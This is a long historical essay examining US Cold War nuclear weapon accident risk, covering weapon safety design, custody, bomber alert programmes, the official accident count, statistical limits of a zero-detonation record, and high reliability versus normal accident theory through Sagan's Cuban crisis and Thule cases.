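# Nuclear Weapon Accident Risk under US Cold War Security Institutions

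## How US nuclear weapons were built, held and kept on alert

During the Cold War the United States built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. From October 1957 it kept a growing share of them loaded on bombers, and later on missiles, that crews could launch within minutes. Some of those bombers crashed. Fires burned weapons, bombs fell from aircraft that broke apart, and crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered plutonium. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 32 accidents in which conventional explosive detonated or burned, or radioactive material escaped. None produced even a partial nuclear explosion.

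It is hard to tell whether the people in charge made the weapons safe or the country was luckier than it knew, partly because the organizations that designed and operated the weapons also investigated the accidents and decided who could read the findings.

### How a weapon was armed

A typical weapon of the period had a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, called the pit, surrounded by a sphere of conventional high explosive fitted with electrical detonators. When the detonators all fire together, the explosive squeezes the pit evenly and a nuclear chain reaction begins. In a hydrogen bomb, the resulting explosion then ignites a second, much larger stage. If the explosive goes off from a single point, for example because a fire has reached it, it squeezes the pit unevenly. In a well-designed weapon, the chemical explosion then blows the pit apart without causing a nuclear explosion.

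Detonators need a pulse of electricity to fire, and designers built much of a nuclear weapon's safety around withholding that pulse. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, compares an ordinary bomb to two lengths of pipe left unconnected until someone wants water, and a nuclear weapon to a connected pipe with a closed valve. Stevens, who spent three decades at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, thinks that long secrecy about the detonators slowed wider understanding of this method.

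A bomb of the late 1950s had several gaps in its firing circuit, which had to be closed in sequence before it could detonate. The Mark 39 hydrogen bomb is a fair example. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (National Security Archive, 2014) includes a Sandia accident report that describes how it worked. A crew member turned a switch in the aircraft from safe to arm. As the bomb dropped away, pins came out of it and freed a generator, which supplied the first electrical power. A parachute opened, and a timer ran down and switched on a high-voltage battery. Only then could the fuze, the device that chooses the moment of explosion, send current to the detonators. Several of these steps responded to falling, and designers realized only gradually that an accident could set them off too, because a bomb that drops out of a disintegrating aircraft falls much like one that a crew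 has released.

Circuits could also behave in ways nobody had planned. Early weapons had a green plug that interrupted the circuit and a red one that completed it. In 1952 or 1953 Stevens, then an Army officer, saw a crew run the final electrical test on a training weapon with dummy explosive. A technician noticed a reading that meant battery power had arrived too early, and pulled out the red plug to make the weapon safe. The detonators fired, which would have killed everyone in the bunker if the explosive had been real. Removing the plug had cut off a voltage that restrained a vacuum tube in the firing circuit.

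### From separable cores to sealed pits

For the first decade, the main safeguard against a nuclear explosion was transporting the core separately from the rest of the bomb. In 1945 crews put the two together on Tinian, the Pacific island where the Hiroshima and Nagasaki raids took off. With the Mark 4 bomb, which entered the stockpile in 1949, the crew inserted the core in the bomb bay after takeoff, which took about half an hour. Later designs had a screw-driven mechanism that inserted the core.

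A bomb without its core cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Richard Brodie, a Sandia engineer whose 1987 safety history the National Security Archive obtained, wrote that keeping the core separate achieved safety in a "visible and almost absolute manner." Stevens calls the control absolute, except against deliberate human action. Brodie's "almost" seems right, because separation gave less protection once the core sat in an insertion mechanism inside the bomb, and less still as cores grew larger. Los Alamos, the AEC's original weapons laboratory, later calculated that some assembled Mark 4 bombs were far more likely to give a nuclear yield from a single-point explosion than later rules would allow.

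Storing the cores separately slowed preparation of the weapons for use. So did the batteries of the early 1950s, which had to be charged externally and then lasted less than a month. Planners worried little about these delays while they expected long warning of an attack, but by 1956 the delays concerned them. In April of that year, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson complained about a rule that kept cores off bombers evacuating their bases in an emergency. He pointed out that such a bomber would have to land again before it could attack. His letter appears in the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy)'s *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

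Sealed-pit weapons, which entered the stockpile in the late 1950s, removed the delay because the factory sealed the core inside its shell of explosive, where it stayed. Donnell lists less maintenance, greater efficiency and a faster response to alert among the attractions. Stevens says the design was attractive mainly because it got more out of scarce nuclear material. Readiness was therefore not the only motive, but it made the design hard to give up. In early 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote that part of the bomber force had to stand on continual alert, fully armed. This was difficult with bombs whose cores were stored in a separate locked room.

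The drawback was that safety became a matter of probability, because a complete weapon was now in the aircraft at all times. Preventing a nuclear explosion in a crash depended on a set of open switches and on the expectation that an accident would set off the explosive at only one point. For the earliest sealed-pit weapons, the Defense Department's limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000, according to a later review that Stevens cites.

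### Who owned the weapons

Congress gave ownership of the weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The AEC designed and made the weapons, and at first it also held them. The laboratories at Los Alamos and, later, Livermore worked on the nuclear parts, and Sandia worked on nearly everything else. The Defense Department stated what weapons it wanted and trained the units that would use them. Strategic Air Command (SAC), part of the Air Force, operated the long-range bombers and the land-based long-range missiles.

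The president approved the size of the stockpile each year, decided which weapons passed from one agency to another, and controlled their use. But Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, and his staff showed Kennedy the instructions the day before Kennedy's inauguration. Congress oversaw the weapons program through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators, nine representatives and its own expert staff. From 1954 the law required the Defense Department, like the AEC, to keep the committee fully and currently informed.

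Two agreements of January 1953 divided weapons work between the AEC and the Defense Department, but Stevens notes that neither dealt with safety. The drafters thought of safety as a wartime concern, since in peacetime the cores would not be in the weapons. Sealed pits made that assumption false within a few years, but the agreements stayed essentially unchanged for decades.

Custody of nuclear weapons, which included counting, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, was disputed from the start. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked President Truman to hand the stockpile to the armed forces, and Truman refused. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, quotes the diary of David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), who heard Truman say at the meeting that "this isn't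 a military weapon" and that it killed women and children.

The refusal lasted about two years. In 1950, after war broke out in Korea, Truman let the military move the non-nuclear parts of bombs to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers, and in 1951 he released a small number of cores to the Air Force on Guam. Eisenhower released many more, but in 1955 he held back every weapon with a yield above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. These stayed in AEC custody even on SAC bases, so the AEC had to post civilian custodians at air bases and aboard warships. This was awkward, and in late 1956 the AEC began appointing base commanders and ships' captains as its custodians instead. In 1959 Eisenhower dropped the yield limit and transferred all the weapons already at military locations, about 82 percent of the stockpile. By 1966 the AEC held only about 6 percent. The military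 received the rest in 1967, a change expected to save 36 jobs and $293,000 a year.

Civilian custody may never have been much of a safeguard. At one storage site around 1950, eleven AEC employees worked beside about 500 military personnel, who did most of the inspection and maintenance. In 1951, at least one person on the AEC side thought its custody was "an empty concept." Still, while cores were kept separate, a soldier who wanted to set off a bomb without permission first had to get the core from a different agency. Sealed pits and the 1959 transfer removed that check at about the same time.

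Meanwhile, the number of weapons that could be involved in an accident grew. When Lilienthal briefed Truman in April 1947, the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled. By the middle of 1959, it had 12,305.

### Ground alert and airborne alert

In the mid-1950s, planners at Strategic Air Command (SAC) reasoned that the Soviet Union would try to make up for its weaker force by destroying American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. They responded with ground alert, which kept loaded bombers near the runway with crews close by, ready to take off within 15 minutes. SAC's official history of its alert force (Strategic Air Command, 1991) dates the start of ground alert to 1 October 1957, before the planners had finished testing the idea. In that first year, 11 percent of SAC's 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers stood alert. The share reached one third in 1960 and, on Kennedy's orders,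 one half in July 1961. The first intercontinental missile with a nuclear warhead joined the alert force in October 1959.

Airborne alert went further by keeping armed bombers in the sky, where a surprise attack on an airfield could not reach them. In one 1959 trial, a single bomber wing kept five B-52s in the air at all times for four months, each flying a 24-hour mission and refueling in flight. By 1961 SAC had flown more than 6,000 of these sorties. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, wanted to publicize them because he thought a deterrent works better if the enemy knows about it. Officials in Washington did not let him do so until 18 January 1961, and even then he had to describe the flights as "airborne indoctrination training." Six days later, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard.

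The flights continued, and during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 SAC flew as many as 75 nuclear-armed missions a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The program ended in 1968 after a B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland.

Ground alert had accidents too. In December 1964, at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana, a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway during an alert exercise, struck a concrete electrical box and caught fire, burning portions of all five nuclear weapons on board. But a bomber in flight can also collide, break up or lose its bombs, possibly over another country.

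### What counts as an accident

An accidental detonation is a nuclear explosion that nobody intended, caused by a crash, a fire, a fault or a mistake. No American weapon has ever detonated this way, but accidents have scattered plutonium. This happens when a weapon's conventional explosive burns or goes off without causing a nuclear explosion, turning the plutonium into fine particles that can cause cancer in people who breathe them. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss warned in 1958 that sealed-pit weapons would bring this danger, and crashes later scattered plutonium at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and at Thule in 1968.

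Unauthorized use occurs when someone deliberately launches or detonates a weapon without the president's authority. Guards and locks, including the coded locks called permissive action links, protect against it. A fireproof switch does not prevent this kind of use. In a war begun on a false alarm, the president gives a valid order because a warning system has wrongly reported an attack, and every weapon works as intended. Making weapons safer would not prevent such a war, so it falls outside the question of accidents and unauthorized use.

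In February 1959 Sandia completed *A Survey of Nuclear Weapon Safety Problems*, apparently written by a young physicist named Carl Carlson. Carlson worried, among other things, that an accidental explosion "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war."

The official definition of a nuclear weapon accident, which Donnell reproduces, cuts across these categories. It covers any unexpected event involving nuclear weapons or their components that results in one of the following:

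- an accidental or unauthorized launch, firing or use, by US or allied forces, of a nuclear-capable weapon system that could create a risk of war
- a nuclear detonation
- a non-nuclear detonation, or the burning, of a weapon or a radioactive component
- radioactive contamination
- the theft, seizure or loss of a weapon or radioactive component, including jettisoning it from an aircraft
- a hazard to the public, "actual or implied"

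This list of outcomes is broad, but a weapon that goes partway through its arming sequence and then stops does not clearly count as an accident. Stevens describes such a case from around the early 1970s, when a test operator connected cables in the wrong order and partly armed a real weapon from the war reserve. He mentions no fire or leak. Donnell's total of 32 accidents is therefore a count of damage and a poor guide to how often a weapon came close to detonating.

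### Always, never and who decides

Governments want a nuclear weapon always to work when ordered and never to explode otherwise. Engineers call this always/never, and the two goals conflict in the wiring. Designers make a weapon more reliable by duplicating parts, so that if one fails the other still passes the signal. To make it safer, they put breaks in series in the circuit, but all of these must close before the weapon can fire, and any one might stick. Reliability took priority at first. Los Alamos had material for only a few bombs, so it aimed for fewer than one dud in 50,000. When material became more plentiful in the early 1950s, a joint committee relaxed the goal to one dud in 100.

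Keeping weapons on alert added a conflict between quick reaction and safety. Looking back in 1978, the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) conceded that quick reaction was not "by any means compatible" with protection against inadvertent detonation or launch. In February 1959, Power wrote that he wanted "a point of balance" between safety and both reliability and quick reaction, and he was unhappy with some of the safety devices his bombers carried. Carlson's study, finished the same month, reached much the same view from the engineers' side. He argued that if weapons had to be ready, safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages," and he tried to estimate some of those percentages. Designers, in his view, would have to give up some safety to have useful weapons at all.

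The agencies agreed on a threshold of acceptable risk and required each design to meet it. Stevens writes that designs that met it should then compete on cost, size and weight, and that nobody should earn a reward for offering a "safer" weapon. This is reasonable if the threshold is right and the calculations behind it are sound, but it gives designers no reason to add extra safety margin in case either is wrong.

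Who set the threshold and who could check it depended on securitized ownership, which means placing a technology under military and secret state agencies on the ground that national security requires it. Secrecy matters as much to this definition as military control. The AEC was a civilian agency but a secretive one, so the weapons were already under secretive control before their long transfer to the armed forces. Under Eisenhower, even the president's orders moving weapons to the military were split into two sets of papers, one with the text and the other with the numbers.

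Securitized ownership may have reduced the risk of accidental detonation and unauthorized use, hidden it, or done both. Stevens recalls that Congress's Joint Committee kept money for weapons research roughly level for decades, so Sandia's engineers expected to spend their whole careers there and to answer for flaws in their old designs. That seems like a good way to make weapons safer. But in an August 1958 briefing, an officer in the same closed system assured Eisenhower that the chance of an inadvertent nuclear detonation, given proper controls, "approaches zero." Carlson's remark about percentages came six months later, in a study classified secret.

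## The case that security institutions kept the weapons safe

Some organizations do dangerous work for years with hardly any serious accidents. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying how they do this. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Their answer, high reliability theory, is the best general reason to think that armed forces and secret agencies could hold thousands of nuclear weapons without accidentally detonating one.

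### High reliability theory

The Berkeley group did its fieldwork in air traffic control, in flight operations on the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and at a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini, all three were puzzling because they failed far less often than organization theory predicted. Bourrier, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits the project with encouraging researchers to study normal operations, whereas accident research usually starts from a disaster and works backwards.

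The theory attributes this success to four conditions. Leaders make safety a priority and fund it, even when that reduces output. The organization maintains redundancy, meaning spare equipment and second people who check the first, so that one failure does not become an accident. Discipline and constant training make people behave predictably, even when no superior is there to instruct them. The organization also learns from its errors, including small ones. Weick and two colleagues later called the state of mind this requires "collective mindfulness," which Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* describes as something people have to keep re-creating in their daily work. People in this state of mind look for small signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most decide.

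Under this theory, military organizations should do well. They can train people all year, double-staff a post, remove anyone who seems unstable and punish anyone who skips a checklist step. They also have no customers to lose when they stop work. On the carriers, the researchers found that even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations, which suggests that an organization with ranks can still defer to expertise. In *The Limits of Safety*, a review of the political scientist Scott Sagan's book of the same name, Robertson notes that high reliability theorists cite those carriers as proof that good organization can prevent serious accidents.

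Commanders who wanted to keep their bombers on alert also had a selfish reason to prevent accidents. Carlson warned in a 1959 study for Sandia that an accidental nuclear detonation could provoke a public and diplomatic reaction that would disastrously curtail military readiness.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), who criticize both high reliability theory and its rival, normal accident theory, argue that reliability and safety are different properties and that an organization can have one without the other. This weakens the comparison with carriers. A bomber force that always gets its bombs off the ground on time is reliable, but that kind of reliability may make an accident more likely. High reliability theory therefore supports the defenders only if the weapons agencies applied their discipline to preventing accidents ("never") as well as to readiness ("always").

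### What the weapons agencies had in their favor

There is decent evidence that security institutions kept the weapons safe, at least some of the time. In the months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, a warhead for the first American long-range missiles had the highest national priority, and the pressure to overlook safety flaws was about as strong as it ever got during the Cold War. The program still canceled its chosen design, the XW-35, by early 1958 because full-scale nuclear tests had shown safety problems with it. Stevens, a project engineer on the warhead, describes a hurried switch to another design.

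Steady budgets and lifelong careers at Sandia also helped the agencies retain knowledge. Military officers and Pentagon appointees moved on every few years, so the people who remembered why a switch was there were mostly at the laboratories. Stevens also describes a norm of crediting engineers who admitted a flaw, even when fixing it meant taking a whole weapon type out of service. In 1962, for example, Sandia's engineers worried that radio and radar emissions could set off small explosive-operated devices inside weapons. They searched the entire stockpile and found one bomb, the B27, that relied on such a device as its main safety switch. The B27s went into inert storage while Sandia redesigned the circuit. A Navy report of rocket motors firing on a non-nuclear missile aboard a carrier had sped up the research, but the weapon's designers themselves found the flaw in the B27 and decided to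 fix it.

The next safeguards were procedural. In 1957 the Air Force set up what Stevens calls the country's first dedicated nuclear safety organization, at Kirtland Air Force Base next to Sandia. Its study group of officers from the main operating commands issued 13 safety studies in its first year and invited Sandia to supply a voting member. An early member, Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, saw that hardware alone could not make the weapons safe enough and that the studies also had to cover crew behavior. Stevens traces the two-person rule and personnel screening to this idea. The Defense Department adopted the study process as a whole in 1960, and every new weapon system had to go through it.

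By the 1980s a system needed formal certification before anyone could use it with a nuclear weapon. Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a course text for military medical staff, lists other safeguards, including written procedures that crews had to follow exactly, safety analysis of computer programs, and inspections to catch units that broke the rules.

Stevens names three conditions for a good safety assessment: managers committed to it, assessors with some independence from the designers, and assessors who know the underlying science. He thought the first mattered most, though in an earlier statement of the same principles he had put technical competence first.

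The bomb racks are a good example of learning from error. Crews used to take the safety pins out of the racks for takeoff and landing so they could drop a bomb in an emergency. With the pins out, one fault could release the weapon. A bomb fell near Kirtland in May 1957, and another fell in March 1958 near Florence, South Carolina, where its conventional explosive injured people on the ground. A lock that the crew worked from the cockpit replaced the pins. It stayed locked if it failed, and in aircraft with several crew members, two had to act to open it. According to the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), locking the bombs in made accidental drops less likely but increased the hazard if the aircraft crashed.

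In 1962, ground crews at an overseas base unloaded four Mark 28 bombs from an alert aircraft and found their arming switches in the armed position. Paul Souder, a Sandia engineer, spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut in a junction box, which had connected an obsolete heating circuit to an arming line and bypassed the crew's control switch. Defenders of the security institutions can fairly admire his persistence, but the Defense Department did not classify the event as an accident, so it is missing from the count usually used to argue publicly that the weapons were safe.

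### The official list

The final government count is 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which produced a nuclear yield. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) reports that the Defense Department's first public list, in 1968, had 17 accidents and the 1977 list had 27. ("Broken Arrow" is the military's term for a serious nuclear weapon accident.) For the final version, government researchers went through the available service and energy department records in the winter of 1980–81 and applied the current definition of an accident to each event. They called the list complete to the best of their knowledge, but acknowledged that they might have missed an early accident.

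They also removed events. In one, a missile's retrorocket fired in Washington State in 1963 without damaging the warhead. In another, a warhead came off a Terrier missile aboard the frigate USS *Luce* in 1966, fell about eight feet and was dented, which counted as a "significant incident" under the rules. Maggelet and Oskins could not find out why four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in 1962 are also missing.

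The remaining accidents include a bomber that vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956 carrying two nuclear cores and no bombs, an explosion of 123,000 pounds of conventional explosive at a Texas storage site, and an attack aircraft that rolled off a carrier's elevator into the Pacific with its pilot and its bomb. Going by the narratives that Reese reprints, 16 of the 32 accidents involved complete weapons. In the others, the core was absent or not inserted, or only weapon parts were present. One of the 16 complete-weapon cases is uncertain because its details were still classified in those narratives. The Center for Defense Information thought it was probably the loss of the submarine USS *Scorpion* in 1968.

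Broader counts are far higher. Journalist Eric Schlosser cites a 1970 study, ordered by Sandia, that covered the years from 1950 to March 1968. It counted 1,200 or more weapons in accidents and incidents that it considered "significant." Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013) describes some lesser-known events from his research, including a missile crushed by an aircraft carrier's elevator, a warhead blown off a Jupiter missile when corrosion set off explosive bolts, and smoke pouring from a warhead after a short circuit. In the 1960s, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* compiled such events for commanders in a restricted document, with new entries due every quarter.

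Dividing 1,200 by 32 doesn't show what share of accidents the government admitted, because the 1,200 are weapons and the 32 are events, and a single event could involve several weapons. Many of the incidents were also minor. Still, as Schlosser says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), a lot depends on the definition of an accident, and near misses can fall outside it. The official claim of no accidents since 1980 also depends on that definition. In 2008 a maintenance crew at a Wyoming missile silo discovered that a fire had burned there five days earlier without anyone noticing. Because the warhead was undamaged, the fire was classed as an incident, not an accident.

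### What a record of zero can prove

Suppose that the 32 accidents were independent and that each had the same chance *p* of causing a nuclear detonation. The chance that none of them did is then (1 − *p*)^32. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would make such a record less than 5 percent likely, which here means any value above 1 − 0.05^(1/32), or about 9 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the record is therefore compatible with a chance of nearly one in eleven per accident, whereas the later design standard was one in a million.

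The assumption that the accidents were alike is false. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang 2012) separates the removable-core accidents, many of which could not have ended in a nuclear explosion, from later accidents with sealed-pit weapons. Counting only the 16 accidents that involved complete weapons raises the ceiling to about 17 percent.

| Chance of nuclear detonation per accident | Chance of none in 32 accidents | Chance of none in 16 accidents |
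|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 72% | 85% |
| 5% | 19% | 44% |
| 9% | 5% | 22% |
| 17% | 0.3% | 5% |

The second row of the table weakens any argument that relies on the count. Someone who began evenly undecided between a risk of one in a hundred and one in a million should, after 16 clean accidents, put about 54 percent on the lower figure, up only slightly from 50. Establishing a risk of one in a million from accidents alone would take about three million clean accidents.

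Counting weapons instead of accidents does not fix the argument. The narratives cover at least 29 complete weapons, excluding the classified case, and 29 independent trials without a nuclear detonation would put the upper limit on the chance of one at about 10 percent per weapon. But the four bombs at Thule went through the same crash and fire, so they were not independent trials. Even treating all 1,200 weapons in the wider count as separate trials, which is far too generous because some of the incidents were trivial, would only lower the limit to about one in 400.

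The sealed-pit accidents also differed from one another. A weapon could produce a nuclear yield if its explosive went off at one point and the design was not one-point safe, or if stray electricity reached the detonators. Most accidents seriously tested only one of these two dangers. The narratives report that the explosive detonated in one complete weapon in Texas in 1958 and in two at Palomares, and the Center for Defense Information believed it detonated in all four at Thule. That is at most seven weapons in three accidents, which is very little evidence of whether weapons met a one-in-a-million requirement for one-point safety.

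When the risks differ between accidents, the 9 or 17 percent is a ceiling on their average, and one accident could have been much riskier than that. If 15 of the accidents had carried no risk and the other had carried a 50 percent risk of a nuclear detonation, there would still have been a 50 percent chance of no detonation. The 1961 Goldsboro crash, in which the bomber's breakup started the arming sequence, is the obvious candidate for an accident with a risk well above the average.

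Defenders can point to the decline in accidents. Eight accidents with complete weapons occurred in the four years from 1958 to 1961, seven in the next seven years, and one between 1969 and 1980. Some of this decline surely came from learning, but the airborne alert flights also ended in 1968, which removed the risk of accidents on those flights. The trend also shows only how often accidents happened, not how likely a weapon was to detonate in one.

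### The engineering reply

Engineers at Sandia understood that a record without accidental detonations was weak evidence of safety. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* reports that the safety department Sandia formed in the late 1960s found too few accidents to support any statistically significant conclusion. It cites physicist Richard Feynman's remark about the space shuttle *Challenger* that in Russian roulette, surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Senior officials were slower to accept this reasoning. In the mid-1970s, a formal review could not establish how unsafe the existing weapons were in some abnormal environments. Officials decided that, since no weapon had detonated by accident, they could study the matter further and improve the stockpile gradually.

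The better defense therefore rests on how the weapons were designed rather than on the count. Donnell argues that designers have to build safety into a nuclear weapon because they cannot achieve it through testing. Destructive tests are too expensive, and no number of them would cover every possible accident. Designers instead rely on properties such as a material's melting point, and arrange the parts so that the weapon stops working before its protection fails. Reviewers from inside and outside the design organization then check the reasoning. If the physics is right, the weapon should be safe even in an accident that nobody imagined.

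Wolfgang explains that engineers could not verify a one-in-a-million failure rate for a single safety system, because they would have to test far more parts than anyone would ever build. They could instead put two independent systems in series, each with a failure rate of one in a thousand, and multiply the rates. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support a rate of one in a thousand at 95 percent confidence, and that many tests is at least conceivable. Multiplying is valid only if the systems fail independently. If one accident in 10,000 involved a fire that defeated both, the true failure rate would be about a hundred times higher than the calculated one.

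This argument is serious and has persuaded some critics of the weapons laboratories. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written by critics who thought the push for ever more safety mainly protected jobs and funding, put the risk of death from a nuclear weapon accident at very roughly a millionth of the risk from other accidents.

But the engineering evidence is strongest for weapons designed after the late 1960s, and all but one of the 32 accidents had happened by then. Donnell himself writes that early safety rested on assumptions with no technical basis, for example that soldered joints would separate in a fire and break the circuit. Sandia's later tests showed that parts could behave unpredictably and let electricity through. For the bombs that SAC flew around the clock in the 1960s, the defenders' case therefore rests on good procedures, some impressive detective work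 and the absence of an accidental nuclear detonation, which would not have been surprising even if the odds of avoiding one had been poor.

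## The case that security institutions hid the danger

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In 1993 Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied the idea to the American nuclear arsenal. He concluded that it had come closer to disaster than the public knew, and that the organizations in charge had often failed to notice this or had covered it up.

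### Normal accident theory

Perrow's theory started from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, Perrow recounts that four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but together they produced correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

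Perrow thought two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, made a system prone to this kind of accident. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see, perhaps because the parts sit close together or share a power supply. In a tightly coupled system, things happen fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone understands it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can usually stand in for an absent teacher. Perrow placed nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning among the systems with both properties.

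In such a system, small failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Perrow calls the result a system accident, and he considers it "normal" because it follows from how the system is built. He expects these accidents to be rare, and catastrophes rarer still, because a catastrophe also requires other conditions, such as the wrong wind direction or a crowd nearby. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad.

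Adding safeguards does not reliably help, partly because each new one could interact with every existing part. A system of 100 parts contains 4,950 pairs that could affect each other, and one extra safety device adds 100 more. Most of these pairs will never matter, but nobody can test them all, let alone the 161,700 possible groups of three among the original parts. A backup may also share a hidden weakness with the thing it backs up, and people who trust it may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Leveson and colleagues find both problems in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The failure of one rubber seal led to the failure of the spare, and having a spare had helped convince managers that they could launch in cold weather.

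In the late 1950s, sealed pits and alert flights made nuclear weapons more tightly coupled, as Perrow defines the term, because they removed the slack that separate cores had provided.

Perrow also thought that tightly coupled systems need central command, because there is no time to confer. But if they are also complex, the people closest to the equipment need discretion, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of failures. He doubted that one organization could provide both.

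### How Sagan tested the two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified records from US national security archives to reconstruct nuclear operations during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the work of the warning system, and the 1968 crash of a bomber in Greenland. He then looked at later alerts to see whether anyone had learned from the earlier problems.

Sagan compared the theories by working out how organizations would behave if each were true, because there had been no accidental nuclear explosions to count. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reproduces his comparison. The table below gives four of its points, each with a case from Sagan's research that favors the pessimists.

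| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Safety comes first | Safety competes with other goals | After the Greenland crash, SAC still planned armed flights over the same base in future crises |
| Backups | They make the whole more reliable than its parts | They add complexity and encourage risk-taking | The crashed bomber was itself a backup for a warning radar |
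| Training | Drills and simulations keep operations reliable | Nobody can train for an accident that nobody has imagined | A simulated attack on a test tape fooled warning officers in 1962 |
| Learning | Organizations learn by trial and error | Blame and false reports cripple learning | Someone altered the evidence of tampering with missiles in Montana |

Sagan regarded the American arsenal as a hard test for the pessimistic theory because everyone involved had an overwhelming interest in avoiding an accidental nuclear war, the troops were disciplined and isolated from civilian life, and money was plentiful. In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz first published in 1995, he adds that the United States had a highly professional military under strong civilian control. If even the United States had serious safety problems, other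 nuclear states should expect worse ones.

This is a reasonable way to choose a case, but a hard case supports a theory only if the theory's predictions hold in it. On the most obvious measure, the optimists' prediction was correct, because no accidental nuclear explosion occurred. Sagan's argument therefore depends on how close the near misses were and on how the organizations behaved afterwards.

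### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis began when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. At its height, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and without authorization, a serious breach of the missile's safety rules. By the time investigators came after the crisis, someone had altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from learning what the officers had done.

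Malmstrom is probably Sagan's best evidence on unauthorized use. Nobody launched anything, and there is no sign that anyone wanted to. But for the sake of readiness, the officers had removed a safeguard in exactly the circumstances it was meant for. High reliability theorists admire front-line workers who work around a foolish rule in an emergency, and these officers may well have thought they were doing this.

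Two other incidents involved the risk of war by misunderstanding, rather than accidental detonation or unauthorized use. Early in the crisis, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a scheduled test. According to Sagan, nobody in the responsible organizations considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret the launch if it knew about the other nine. On 28 October, officers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) heard that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. They learned that it was a false alarm only when no explosion occurred. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba.

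Sagan found that in each case higher authorities either never heard about the safety problem or failed to recognize it, and the procedures did not change. American commands repeated many of the same risky operations during the brief nuclear alert of October 1973.

A defender of these institutions could answer that Sagan searched for alarming incidents, and that a list of them leaves out the uneventful flights. SAC's B-52s flew about 20 million miles on airborne alert during and after the crisis without a reported accident. The objection is fair against any attempt to estimate a probability from his cases. It is weaker against the finding about learning, which depends on what people did after something had gone wrong.

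### The bomber over Thule

On 21 January 1968 a B-52 was circling at 35,000 feet above Thule, an American air base in Greenland. It carried four hydrogen bombs with yields of up to 1.45 megatons each, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026). The crew's job was to watch the base's radar, which was meant to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic.

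The bomber was there because SAC distrusted its other sources of information. If the link to the radar went dead, commanders would not know whether a cable had failed or a Soviet attack had destroyed the base. NORAD had therefore installed "bomb alarm" sensors at Thule that could report a nuclear explosion by radio. SAC wanted to be certain and to control the means of warning itself, so it also kept a bomber overhead. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs because it belonged to the airborne alert force.

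Sagan says nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters imagined that this aircraft might crash and one of its bombs explode. A nuclear explosion close to the base could have cut the radar link and triggered the sensors, and the bomber would have stopped answering its radio. Commanders would have had what looked like three separate signs of a Soviet attack, all caused by one American aircraft that was meant to be an extra safeguard. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

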